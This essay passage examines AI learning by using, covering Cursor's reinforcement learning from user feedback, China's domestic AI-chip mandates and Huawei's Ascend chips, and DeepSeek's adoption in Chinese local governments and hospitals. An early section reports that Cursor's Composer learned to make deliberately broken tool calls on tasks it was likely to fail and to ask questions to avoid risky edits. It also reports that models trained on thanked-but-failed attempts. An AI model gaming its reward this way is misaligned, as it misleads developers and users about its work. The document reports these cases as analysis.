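Companies with many users have gone further. The coding tool Cursor suggests edits as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained it on which suggestions people accepted. In a simplified version of their reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

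$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two gives about 1% more accepted suggestions than before. Users were interrupted less, which is a real improvement, but the model had mainly learned when to keep quiet.

Cursor also retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Simulated coding tasks remain the main way to train such models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from real conversations, including on reasoning tasks, and predicts much larger gains from models that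 learn continuously. Composer learns almost continuously, but Cursor's figures don't yet show gains that large.

On this evidence, usage data make a model more pleasant and convenient to use but add much less to its underlying ability. The leading laboratories may have made larger gains that they have not published. Still, a country whose models lag because they had less computing power is unlikely to catch up by requiring civil servants to use them.

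Learning from users can also go wrong. Composer at first received no penalty for calling a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor's engineers found and fixed both problems, and test each version before release. An agency that followed Apollo's rule of retesting after every change would have to retest several times a day or insist on a version that doesn't change.

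Users may not know whether an answer was right. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulations in which small models worked by day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In a customer service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Larger models may judge such reactions better, but no model can learn from a reaction what the user did not know. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) likewise warns that a reply may give no reliable basis for lasting changes. Someone who thanks a tax office chatbot for an answer about a deduction may find out months later that it was wrong.

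The data also do not automatically reach the developer. GitHub found that programmers accepted more of its assistant's suggestions after it trained the assistant on Microsoft employees' interactions, and since April 2026 it has used individual subscribers' data unless they opt out. It does not use data from business and enterprise customers, the customers most like a ministry. Some government contracts forbid such training. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that much of the knowledge from daily use, such as better tests and instructions, accumulates in the organisation that deploys a model. A ministry that keeps this knowledge can switch suppliers more easily, which preserves its leverage, but the developer then learns less.

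Medical records are probably the closest equivalent to police video today. States hold huge numbers of them, and Beraja and colleagues name health as one of the fields where their mechanism could apply. Hospitals also often find out later whether a diagnosis was correct, so developers would not have to rely on whether the patient was satisfied. If developers get access to those outcomes, China's campaign to put AI into hospitals could improve the models more than the same number of office users would. But leaked records could seriously harm patients.

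## China's orders to use domestic AI chips

Unlike the Chinese police, who chose to buy facial recognition software, buyers of AI chips in China are being steered away from a product many of them prefer, the American company Nvidia's chips. China's measures could speed up progress through learning by using. But the United States was restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China over the same period, and that alone would have sent many buyers to domestic makers.

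### From quiet pressure to a quota

In 2025 the H20 was the best AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports that the Chinese government urged technology companies not to use the H20. Because the pressure was informal, outsiders can't tell how many purchases it stopped.

In November 2025, Reuters reported a stricter measure, citing two unnamed sources. New data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. According to eWeek's summary, *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025), data centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while regulators would decide case by case on those nearer completion. One project in a north-western province had planned to use Nvidia chips but stopped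 before construction began. The government had not announced the rule.

This funding condition applies widely because most large data centres in China had received at least some state money. AI data centre projects had attracted more than 100 billion dollars of it since 2021. Even a private company that accepted a small local grant could lose the right to install foreign chips.

By July 2026 Bloomberg had reported a plan to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan (294 billion dollars) on data centres over five years. Domestic companies would supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. This requirement is looser than the November rule because it allows some foreign products, but it covers far more future spending.

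The market was already moving in the same direction. In June 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast how China's AI server market would divide (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*).

| Source of chips | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% | 23% |
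| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

Nvidia estimates its share of China's market for AI data centre chips at about zero. TrendForce's figure covers all foreign suppliers. Chips that reached China through the grey market may explain some of the remaining gap, but the two figures are hard to reconcile fully.

In September 2026 the government eased its restrictions on Nvidia chips. The industry ministry asked ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and other companies how many RTX PRO 5500 cards, a new Nvidia product for professional workstations, they planned to buy. It told some companies that it intended to authorise the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which draws on a report by the news site The Information. ByteDance wanted about a million cards because it needed more chips than Huawei and other domestic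 suppliers could provide. The November rule could still apply to state-funded data centres. For companies that paid for their own data centres, Chinese policy now looked more like a system of import permits that officials could loosen when domestic chips ran short.

### DeepSeek's failed training run

The Chinese developer DeepSeek was an early test of official pressure to use domestic chips. After it trained its successful R1 model on about 50,000 Nvidia chips, Chinese authorities encouraged it to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei* relays what three people told the Financial Times about the attempt.

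DeepSeek ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of Huawei's software. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's data centres, but DeepSeek still never completed a fully successful training run on the Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. The failure was a main reason R2 missed its planned May launch, though a shortage of Nvidia chips also contributed.

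So the pressure's immediate effect was to delay a leading Chinese model. The failed run could still have helped Huawei, which has its own Pangu models but, as *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) points out, no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips. DeepSeek bore much of the cost of finding the chips' faults, and Huawei could sell the improvements to other customers.

### What had to improve

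Stability matters so much because training divides one calculation among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. If one chip fails, the others wait. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 chips has a failure about every 44 hours, and a cluster of 50,000 has one about every 53 minutes. After a serious failure, engineers reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. A chip failure during inference is much less disruptive, since it interrupts only the copy of the model running on that chip while other copies keep answering users.

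Connections between chips became more important as developers adopted "mixture-of-experts" models. These use only a small part of the model for each token, and the parts sit on different chips, so data constantly moves between chips. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 chips in one rack. Epoch AI considers connecting chips arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive.

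The software problem has built up over many years because developers wrote most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger. Each basic operation in a model needs a small program, called a kernel, that suits the chip's circuits and memory, and a badly fitted kernel leaves much of the chip idle. Huawei reported using about 30% of the theoretical computing power of roughly 6,000 Ascend chips in a carefully tuned training run (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*).

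One hardware obstacle was the lack of support for FP8, an eight-bit number format that DeepSeek uses in training to save memory and computing power. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, can't process FP8 directly, so DeepSeek had to convert its models to a different format to run them on it. The newer Ascend 950 series supports FP8. A demanding customer might prompt such a change, but Huawei would probably have made it anyway because Nvidia's chips already supported the format.

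### Training on domestic chips in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, after working with Huawei to make it run well on Ascend chips. The achievement was still mainly in inference, or running a trained model. South China Morning Post noted at the time that the most advanced Chinese models relied on American chips for training. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but did not say which part. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, places much heavier demands on a cluster than most of the later refinement, called post-training.

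In June, Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen completed post-training of DeepSeek's largest model, updating all 1.6 trillion parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cites a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in the result because Huawei has its headquarters in the city. The run was a clear advance on 2025, but it doesn't show that Ascend chips can handle pre-training by a leading laboratory. In the example above, a cluster of this size would go nearly two days between failures.

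The delivery company Meituan provided stronger evidence. It disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, also with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham tested whether this was plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation allows six operations per active parameter per token:

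$$6 \times (48 \times 10^{9}) \times (35 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}$$

Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something like it. Assuming chips of that kind, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of them would have needed about 33 days for the training run. Meituan said it never had to return to an earlier saved version because of a problem in training, but it did not disclose how long the run took, how efficiently it used the chips or how often they failed. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

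If Cunningham is right about the chips, Meituan succeeded with an older generation of hardware than the 910C. This makes it less likely that better chips explain most of the progress since DeepSeek's failure. Meituan designed the model around the weaknesses of its hardware. It reduced how much text the model examines at each step, moved some of the work from calculation to memory, and divided the training among the chips in several ways. It also arranged the chips in groups with fast internal connections, which it says raised pre-training speed by about 30%. Much of this knowledge belongs to Meituan, as the chips' user, and spreads to other Chinese developers only if Meituan publishes it or its engineers change jobs.

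On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software tools, including kernels and programs for moving data between chips. In December it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips for paying customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Smaller companies can use this code instead of writing their own, which makes domestic chips more useful to them without any change to the hardware.

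DeepSeek's figures suggest that the chips can make money. Each Ascend 950DT earns 118 yuan (17.60 dollars) an hour at off-peak prices, according to a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). If the chip costs about 20,000 dollars, as Epoch AI assumes, it would earn that back in about 47 days of constant use, not counting electricity and the rest of the data centre.

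Specialists disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Shan and Patel, who tested an Ascend 950 chip, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA and expects Ascend chips to perform worse in practice than their specifications imply. Both views could be right for different users. DeepSeek has engineers who can rewrite kernels, but a provincial data centre that installs Ascend chips to comply with the November rule probably doesn't, so it will depend on what companies like DeepSeek release.

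The clearest evidence of learning by using is a report that DeepSeek now helps to shape the design of Huawei's future chips. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people familiar with the work. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to make the Ascend 950 the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If that run succeeds, DeepSeek will have gone from its failed 2025 attempt to a full training run in about two years, but this plan could fail too.

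### The remaining gap

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips equal one from Nvidia. Cunningham found that the ratio depends on the task. The table gives Cunningham's estimates of how many Huawei Ascend chips match one Nvidia GB300.

| Task | Ascend chips per Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Storing and moving data in memory | about 2 |
| Raw calculation and inference | 3 to 5 |
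| Training a leading model | 8 to 10 |

Huawei's chips do better at inference because answering users often depends more on reading the model from memory than on calculation. Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300.

Western commentators rank Kimi K3, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot, among the leading models. Cunningham estimates that a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to pre-train a model of that size, with a plausible range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days. The final run may account for only a fifth or less of a project's computing power, because developers try out many smaller versions first. Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support such a project.

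### Beijing's orders and Washington's controls

The November 2025 rule covered Nvidia's B200 and H200, which American export controls already restricted. For those chips, the rule could affect only what arrived through the grey market or under a special licence. The rule itself had more effect on the H20, which Nvidia was allowed to sell.

US export restrictions are also an obvious cause of some of the most impressive uses of domestic chips. Zhipu AI said it ran its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on 100,000 domestic chips during a trial that processed 62 trillion tokens. But according to another Global Times report, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), the United States had in January 2025 put Zhipu affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Zhipu therefore had a strong reason to use domestic chips whatever Beijing wanted.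 Shan and Patel similarly describe DeepSeek as a company with good models that can't buy the computing power it needs.

A change in American rules in late 2026 helps separate the two influences. On 19 November, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain transfers of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Within two weeks, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips because of the new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (4.2 billion dollars) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of that, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers*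 (2026).

After more than a year of Chinese government pressure, Tencent, one of the country's largest companies, still planned to spend billions of dollars on Nvidia products. An American rule then put up to half of that spending in doubt. This suggests that the export controls affected large private companies more than Chinese policy did, although Tencent might have planned to spend even more on Nvidia without the earlier pressure. State-funded data centres may be different, because they are more exposed to orders from Beijing and probably less able to rent foreign chips abroad.

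The two policies also overlap, so it is misleading to give each a share of the credit. A company that fears losing access to Nvidia has reason to adapt its software to Ascend chips, whether it expects Washington or Beijing to cut it off. If either policy alone would have persuaded it, removing only the mandate would have changed little. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the American controls to faster Chinese chip production but calls this a correlation, and the same caution applies to claims about the mandate. The effect of the Chinese orders would be much easier to see if the United States lifted its controls and Beijing kept its own rules.

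### Too little memory

A mandate can speed up learning by doing only if it leads factories to make more chips, but Huawei was already struggling to make enough and seemed to have more buyers than it could supply. American sanctions made it hard for Huawei to get AI chips to potential customers for much of 2025, according to a technology blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society. In 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950PR chips before V4 came out, and The Information reported that the price rose by 20% within weeks. DeepSeek warned that its service would have limited capacity until the second half of the year, when more Ascend chips would arrive.

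The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the memory from the sources it could find.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
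|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's total of 1.5 million chips is almost twice the 800,000 of 2025, but about a third of them depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during 2026. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is much more powerful, so Huawei's output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that figure could stay around 1% until 2028.

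Chip manufacture limits output too. Huawei's leading manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines because of export controls, so its processes produce fewer good chips. A rough formula for the share of pieces of silicon without a defect is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre and $A$ is the area. The Ascend 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 26% of the larger pieces would be free of defects, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason for the smaller design. Huawei also sorts both processors and memory by quality and pairs weak processors with weak memory, as Shan and Patel found, because only a fraction of each meets the target specification.

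If memory supply limits how many chips can be made, an order to buy domestic ones mostly changes who gets them. An Ascend chip in a state-funded data centre is unavailable to ByteDance. The order would then add very little learning from production. If it raised Huawei's 2026 output by 10%, from about 1.36 million to 1.5 million chips, cumulative output since the start of 2025 would be 2.3 million instead of 2.16 million. Even at the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, the next chip would cost only 2% less to make.

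Reallocation could even slow the learning that comes from using the chips. DeepSeek reportedly received about 16,000 Huawei chips and has used them to find faults, write software and influence future designs. The same chips in a half-used provincial data centre would produce much less feedback. Allocating scarce chips to the customers most able to push them to their limits would be better for learning, and these customers may be private companies with no state funding.

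The November rule also lets buyers choose any domestic make, which spreads orders across many companies. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. Their products use different software and connections, so developers can't easily combine them to train one model. Each maker also gains less production experience than one or two firms would if they got all the orders, as happened with Chinese batteries. However, buyers are in a good position to bargain when they can run the same model on several makes of chip, because they can threaten to switch. More than ten Chinese chip makers, for example, had prepared their products to run a new SenseTime model on the day it came out in November 2026.

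The best argument that the mandate adds something is that guaranteed demand could, over several years, ease the memory shortage by making new factories a safer investment. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of standard memory chips, is expanding its production of HBM. Its shares rose by almost 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance then signed a 7 billion dollar supply agreement with it. But memory was scarce worldwide, and American controls had cut Chinese firms off from foreign HBM, so CXMT had good reasons to expand without a mandate. The 2 trillion yuan plan could matter more, because it includes five years of promised purchases, which is long enough to affect decisions about new factories.

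### Orders for three million Nvidia cards

The large companies seem to want Nvidia's chips. When the ministry relaxed its rules, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about 11,400 dollars each, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese customers ordered more than 6 million in all. Nvidia designed the card for workstations, not for large data centres, but it was among the most powerful products the companies could still buy from Nvidia.

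These numbers probably exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect a seller to ration its product have reason to ask for more than they need. One source said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5 to 10% of what they requested, which would give the three companies 150,000 to 300,000 of the 3 million cards they ordered. Another source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027.

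The preference for Nvidia also depends on scarcity. Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that Chinese companies avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025 because they thought it too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since stopped making the RTX 6000D, and the card's price in China has doubled. The companies plan to use the new cards mainly for inference, the task at which Ascend chips compete best. So the orders show that companies can't get enough chips of any kind and would buy many more from Nvidia if both governments let them, not that buyers think Ascend chips are bad.

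Huawei could have sold every chip it made in 2026 without an order from Beijing. The mandate therefore affected the number of chips sold less than it affected how customers used them. It led to uses they would not have chosen, such as DeepSeek's attempt to train R2. One such attempt can expose more faults than thousands of routine sales. But DeepSeek was short of Nvidia chips when it did its later work on Ascend chips, so it may well have done that work without the mandate.

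Refusing foreign chips during a shortage also reduces China's computing power. The H20s that companies turned down in 2025 would have added to the supply while taking few sales from a domestic supplier already struggling to deliver. The ministry's change of course in September suggests that officials had recognized this. China was ready to loosen its rules for some buyers within a year, whereas Brazil kept its computer market reserve for about fifteen years.

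### Slower training and weaker foreign controls

Scarce computing power slows the development of Chinese models, because developers with weaker chips take longer to complete a training run and can run fewer experiments. People who fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it might welcome the delay. But the shortage can also harm safety, because safety tests need the same chips as training and inference, and a company short of computing power may cut the tests first. Most of the delay comes from export controls and the memory shortage, and the mandate adds to it only where companies could have bought foreign chips but didn't.

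Scarcity also encourages designs that use computing power more efficiently, which can weaken rules based on measuring it. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Cunningham assumed that Moonshot trained it on as much text as LongCat was trained on, and estimated that pre-training took less than a quarter of the threshold. By that estimate, a regulator using the threshold to choose which models to examine would have missed Kimi K3, one of China's best models.

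An independent supply of chips also reduces what foreign governments can achieve by withholding theirs. Those governments can probably no longer prevent a single large project. Huawei should produce more than a million Ascend 950s in 2026, about ten times the upper end of Cunningham's estimate for a project on the scale of K3, although 750,000 of them have the slower memory. But they can still limit how many such projects China runs at once and how many people can use the resulting models.

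That influence may last for years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. As China's own production grows, American leverage will depend less on refusing to sell Nvidia chips and more on keeping memory and chip-making machines out of China. Huawei's 2026 chips contain smuggled HBM, which shows that such controls are hard to enforce.

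Losing this leverage matters for safety if governments would have used it to make AI safer. The United States could, for example, offer chips in return for independent testing of the models that Chinese companies train on them. A company that can buy enough Ascend chips has little reason to accept such terms. So far, though, the United States has used its controls mainly to keep China behind. This gives China a strong reason to escape them and makes a safety agreement harder to reach.

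The same policy gives the Chinese government some control over computing power. Its industry ministry collects companies' plans to buy Nvidia cards and decides which purchases to authorise, and a few domestic firms make most of the alternatives. Officials could give chips first to developers that pass safety tests. The rules reported so far cover only where the chips come from, not what companies may train with them.

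## China's campaign to put AI into offices, hospitals and factories

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced "AI Plus", a policy to get nearly every part of the economy and the state to use AI. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy is separate from China's chip rules, which govern whose hardware a data centre may install. Hundreds of hospitals and dozens of local governments had installed DeepSeek's models before the announcement, so some of the best evidence on rapid adoption predates the targets.

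### Orders for officials, encouragement for companies

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and ministries and gave orders only to them. They must carry out the policy in ways that suit local conditions and achieve real results, while the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates their work. The State Council uses much softer wording for everyone else. It encourages companies to build AI into their strategies, supports the use of AI in farming and promotes it in finance, law and transport. Companies don't have to buy anything, and there is no stated penalty for provinces that miss the targets.

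The policy doesn't require the AI to be Chinese either. It works as a domestic adoption mandate only when combined with other measures, such as the chip rules and a registration system that lets the internet regulator control which models government offices can use.

The policy reaches officials and state-owned firms through plans and budgets. The State Council called for more public funding, wider use of government procurement and better evaluation of state capital invested in AI. It didn't tell anyone to count AI use in performance reviews, though provinces and ministries could add that themselves. It also asked for "fault tolerance" in AI trials, which would reduce the risk to officials who approve projects that fail. Officials might then be more willing to admit failures, or less careful about which projects they start.

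Some state-owned firms had begun adopting AI before the policy. In February 2025 a market expert told MNI, a financial news service, that they were becoming large buyers of devices with DeepSeek stored on them.

The follow-up plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), is more specific. By 2027 officials want three to five general-purpose models in deep use across the sector, and they will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Choosing showcase companies can spread good methods, but it also rewards companies for using AI in ways that are visible to visitors.

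### What the 70% counts

The widely reported 70% and 90% figures are correct, but it is unclear what they measure. In the English translation, they refer to the penetration of new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), also includes the words "and other applications" (等应用). The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables.

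Even state media disagreed about what the percentage refers to. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) reported a target for smart devices. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, written for a state science newspaper, reported a target for AI applications in six priority areas. The State Council did not say whether the percentage refers to people, organisations or devices, or who would measure it.

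This matters because some versions of the target would be met almost automatically. If people replace their phones every four years and every new phone has AI features, three-quarters of phones will count toward the target within three years, even if nobody uses the features. A target for the share of hospitals or factories that rely on AI for important work would be far harder to reach and much more informative.

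Local governments have filled the gap in different ways. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) repeats the national wording almost exactly but promises 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025) sets a countable target of at least ten million AI computers, ten million AI phones and ten million other new AI devices by 2027, but this is really a target for the city's electronics industry. Chongqing's figures suggest that local officials may try to exceed Beijing's targets, though one city is weak evidence that they are competing to do so.

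### Seven hundred million users

The most recent national figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use. CNNIC estimated that more than 700 million people, or over 50%, used generative AI in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's report on the survey. The percentage seems to refer to the whole population, not just internet users, because the two numbers imply a total of about 1.4 billion.

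Most people use AI casually. China National Radio's summary of the same survey reports that 76.0% of users ask it questions, 47.8% use it for pictures or video, and 32.5% use it for work summaries, minutes or slides. The last group would be about 230 million people, or a sixth of the population. Use of AI office tools more than doubled in a year.

Over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI in some form. NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said on 3 November 2026 that China had more than 56,000 "smart factories", according to National Business Daily's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026). Neither number measures how much of the work AI does in these factories or whether it increases their output. None of these figures counts devices and agents, so they cannot show whether China will meet its 70% target.

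### DeepSeek in city halls

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download it, modify it and use it commercially for free. China Daily (2025) reported that by early February, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had installed R1 on its own systems to support more than 20,000 civil servants. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding, which found that 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek's models by early March.

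No national order required this, and the central government had not announced whether it would use DeepSeek itself. But China's leaders, newly confident after R1's success, encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Officials have good reason to treat a party chief's advice as more than a suggestion, and Zhengzhou's party chief urged officials there to master DeepSeek and use it, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025).

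Local governments mostly used the model for routine work. Guiyang used it in a chatbot and its non-emergency complaints hotline, but also in an emergency dispatch system that could recommend first aid. Beijing launched a 24-hour service, promoted as an "AI civil servant", to help businesses register and file forms. Shenzhen told residents that it had tested the model rigorously and that staff would remain available around the clock.

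Xiamen published a list of more than 100 possible uses of AI, with a contact for each so that companies could pitch their products. CSET found that most involved harmless tasks such as catching errors in paperwork, while several, mainly from district governments, were for surveillance. Such a list could help with learning by using because it gives suppliers a specific problem and a person who knows whether they have solved it.

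Guangzhou reported that waiting times on its hotline had fallen by 43% and that the system routed requests with 97% accuracy, according to China Services Info. A convincing evaluation would also compare the hotline with similar ones that had not adopted the model, and check whether callers got their problems solved.

R1 was free and among the best models available, so many governments would probably have tried it without encouragement. Official pressure may have determined how quickly they did so and how many announced it. The effects of R1's appeal and of official pressure are hard to separate because DeepSeek's reputation and its political support grew in the same weeks.

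### From release to diagnosis in weeks

Hospitals adopted DeepSeek's models just as fast, with more at stake. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues) searched the websites and official WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals for deployments. The first one it found was at a hospital in Guangzhou on 10 February 2025. Within a month there were 37, and by late June there were 58 across 48 hospitals. *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (Shen) reported that at least 300 hospitals of all kinds were using the models for diagnosis or medical decisions by early March.

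Of the 58 deployments, some of which had more than one purpose, 60% were meant to help with diagnosis, 40% with recommending treatments or drugs, 50% with clinical records and 48% with appointments. Hospitals in some other countries had begun with paperwork, where a mistake is easier to catch, but many of these deployments were meant to help with medical decisions from the start.

Few hospitals showed that they had tested the model first. Jiang and colleagues found that 36% of the announcements mentioned an assessment before deployment and 22% gave a result. None explained which cases the hospital had used or how it had calculated the score. Only 9% identified risks and ways to deal with them. A hospital may test a model without writing about it on WeChat, so these percentages are a better measure of what hospitals disclosed than of how careful they were.

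The hospitals that did publish results reported higher accuracy than most researchers found.

| Task | Accuracy in hospital announcements | Accuracy in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90 to 100% | 62 to 92.5% |
| Treatment and drug recommendations | 85 to 95% | 64 to 87% |
| Patient services and education | 86 to 98% | 47.5 to 100% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the hospitals and the researchers used different cases and scoring methods, and the last row of studies includes teaching for medical trainees. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 test cases. If a model gets 19 of 21 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 97%. Most of this research came after the hospitals had acted, and only two of the 27 studies appeared before April 2025.

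Many hospitals also ran a weaker model than the full version of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They used "distilled" versions, smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the large one. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, found that eight of ten hospitals outside the top group used versions with 32 or 70 billion parameters. They estimate that the hardware for the 32-billion version costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, compared with at least 2 million for the full model. The smaller version may be adequate for paperwork, but a test of the full model is poor evidence that a distilled one can diagnose patients safely. More than half of the announcements that Jiang and colleagues read did not name the version.

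### Feared harm and recorded harm

In 2025 a group of medical researchers in China, including Wong Tien Yin, the head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, wrote in the journal JAMA that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". They warned that its plausible but false answers could create "substantial clinical risk". Doctors who trusted the model too much could make wrong diagnoses, while more careful ones would have to spend time checking its answers when a patient needed a quick decision.

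They also worried about security. Hospitals usually installed the models on their own computers to keep patient records private, but this made each hospital responsible for protecting its system, and many lacked the expertise. A cloud provider can fix a weakness for all its customers at once, but hundreds of separate installations have to be fixed one by one.

These were predictions of harm. Thome found no widespread reports of outages or failures in government services by late March 2025, though that was very early. For hospitals, nobody appears to have measured whether patients did better or worse. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies, none of which tested a model as installed in any of the 48 hospitals. A year later there was more evidence, but it was not much better. Zhang et al. (2026) reviewed research on DeepSeek in medicine and judged it mostly low in quality and dependent on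 simulated cases.

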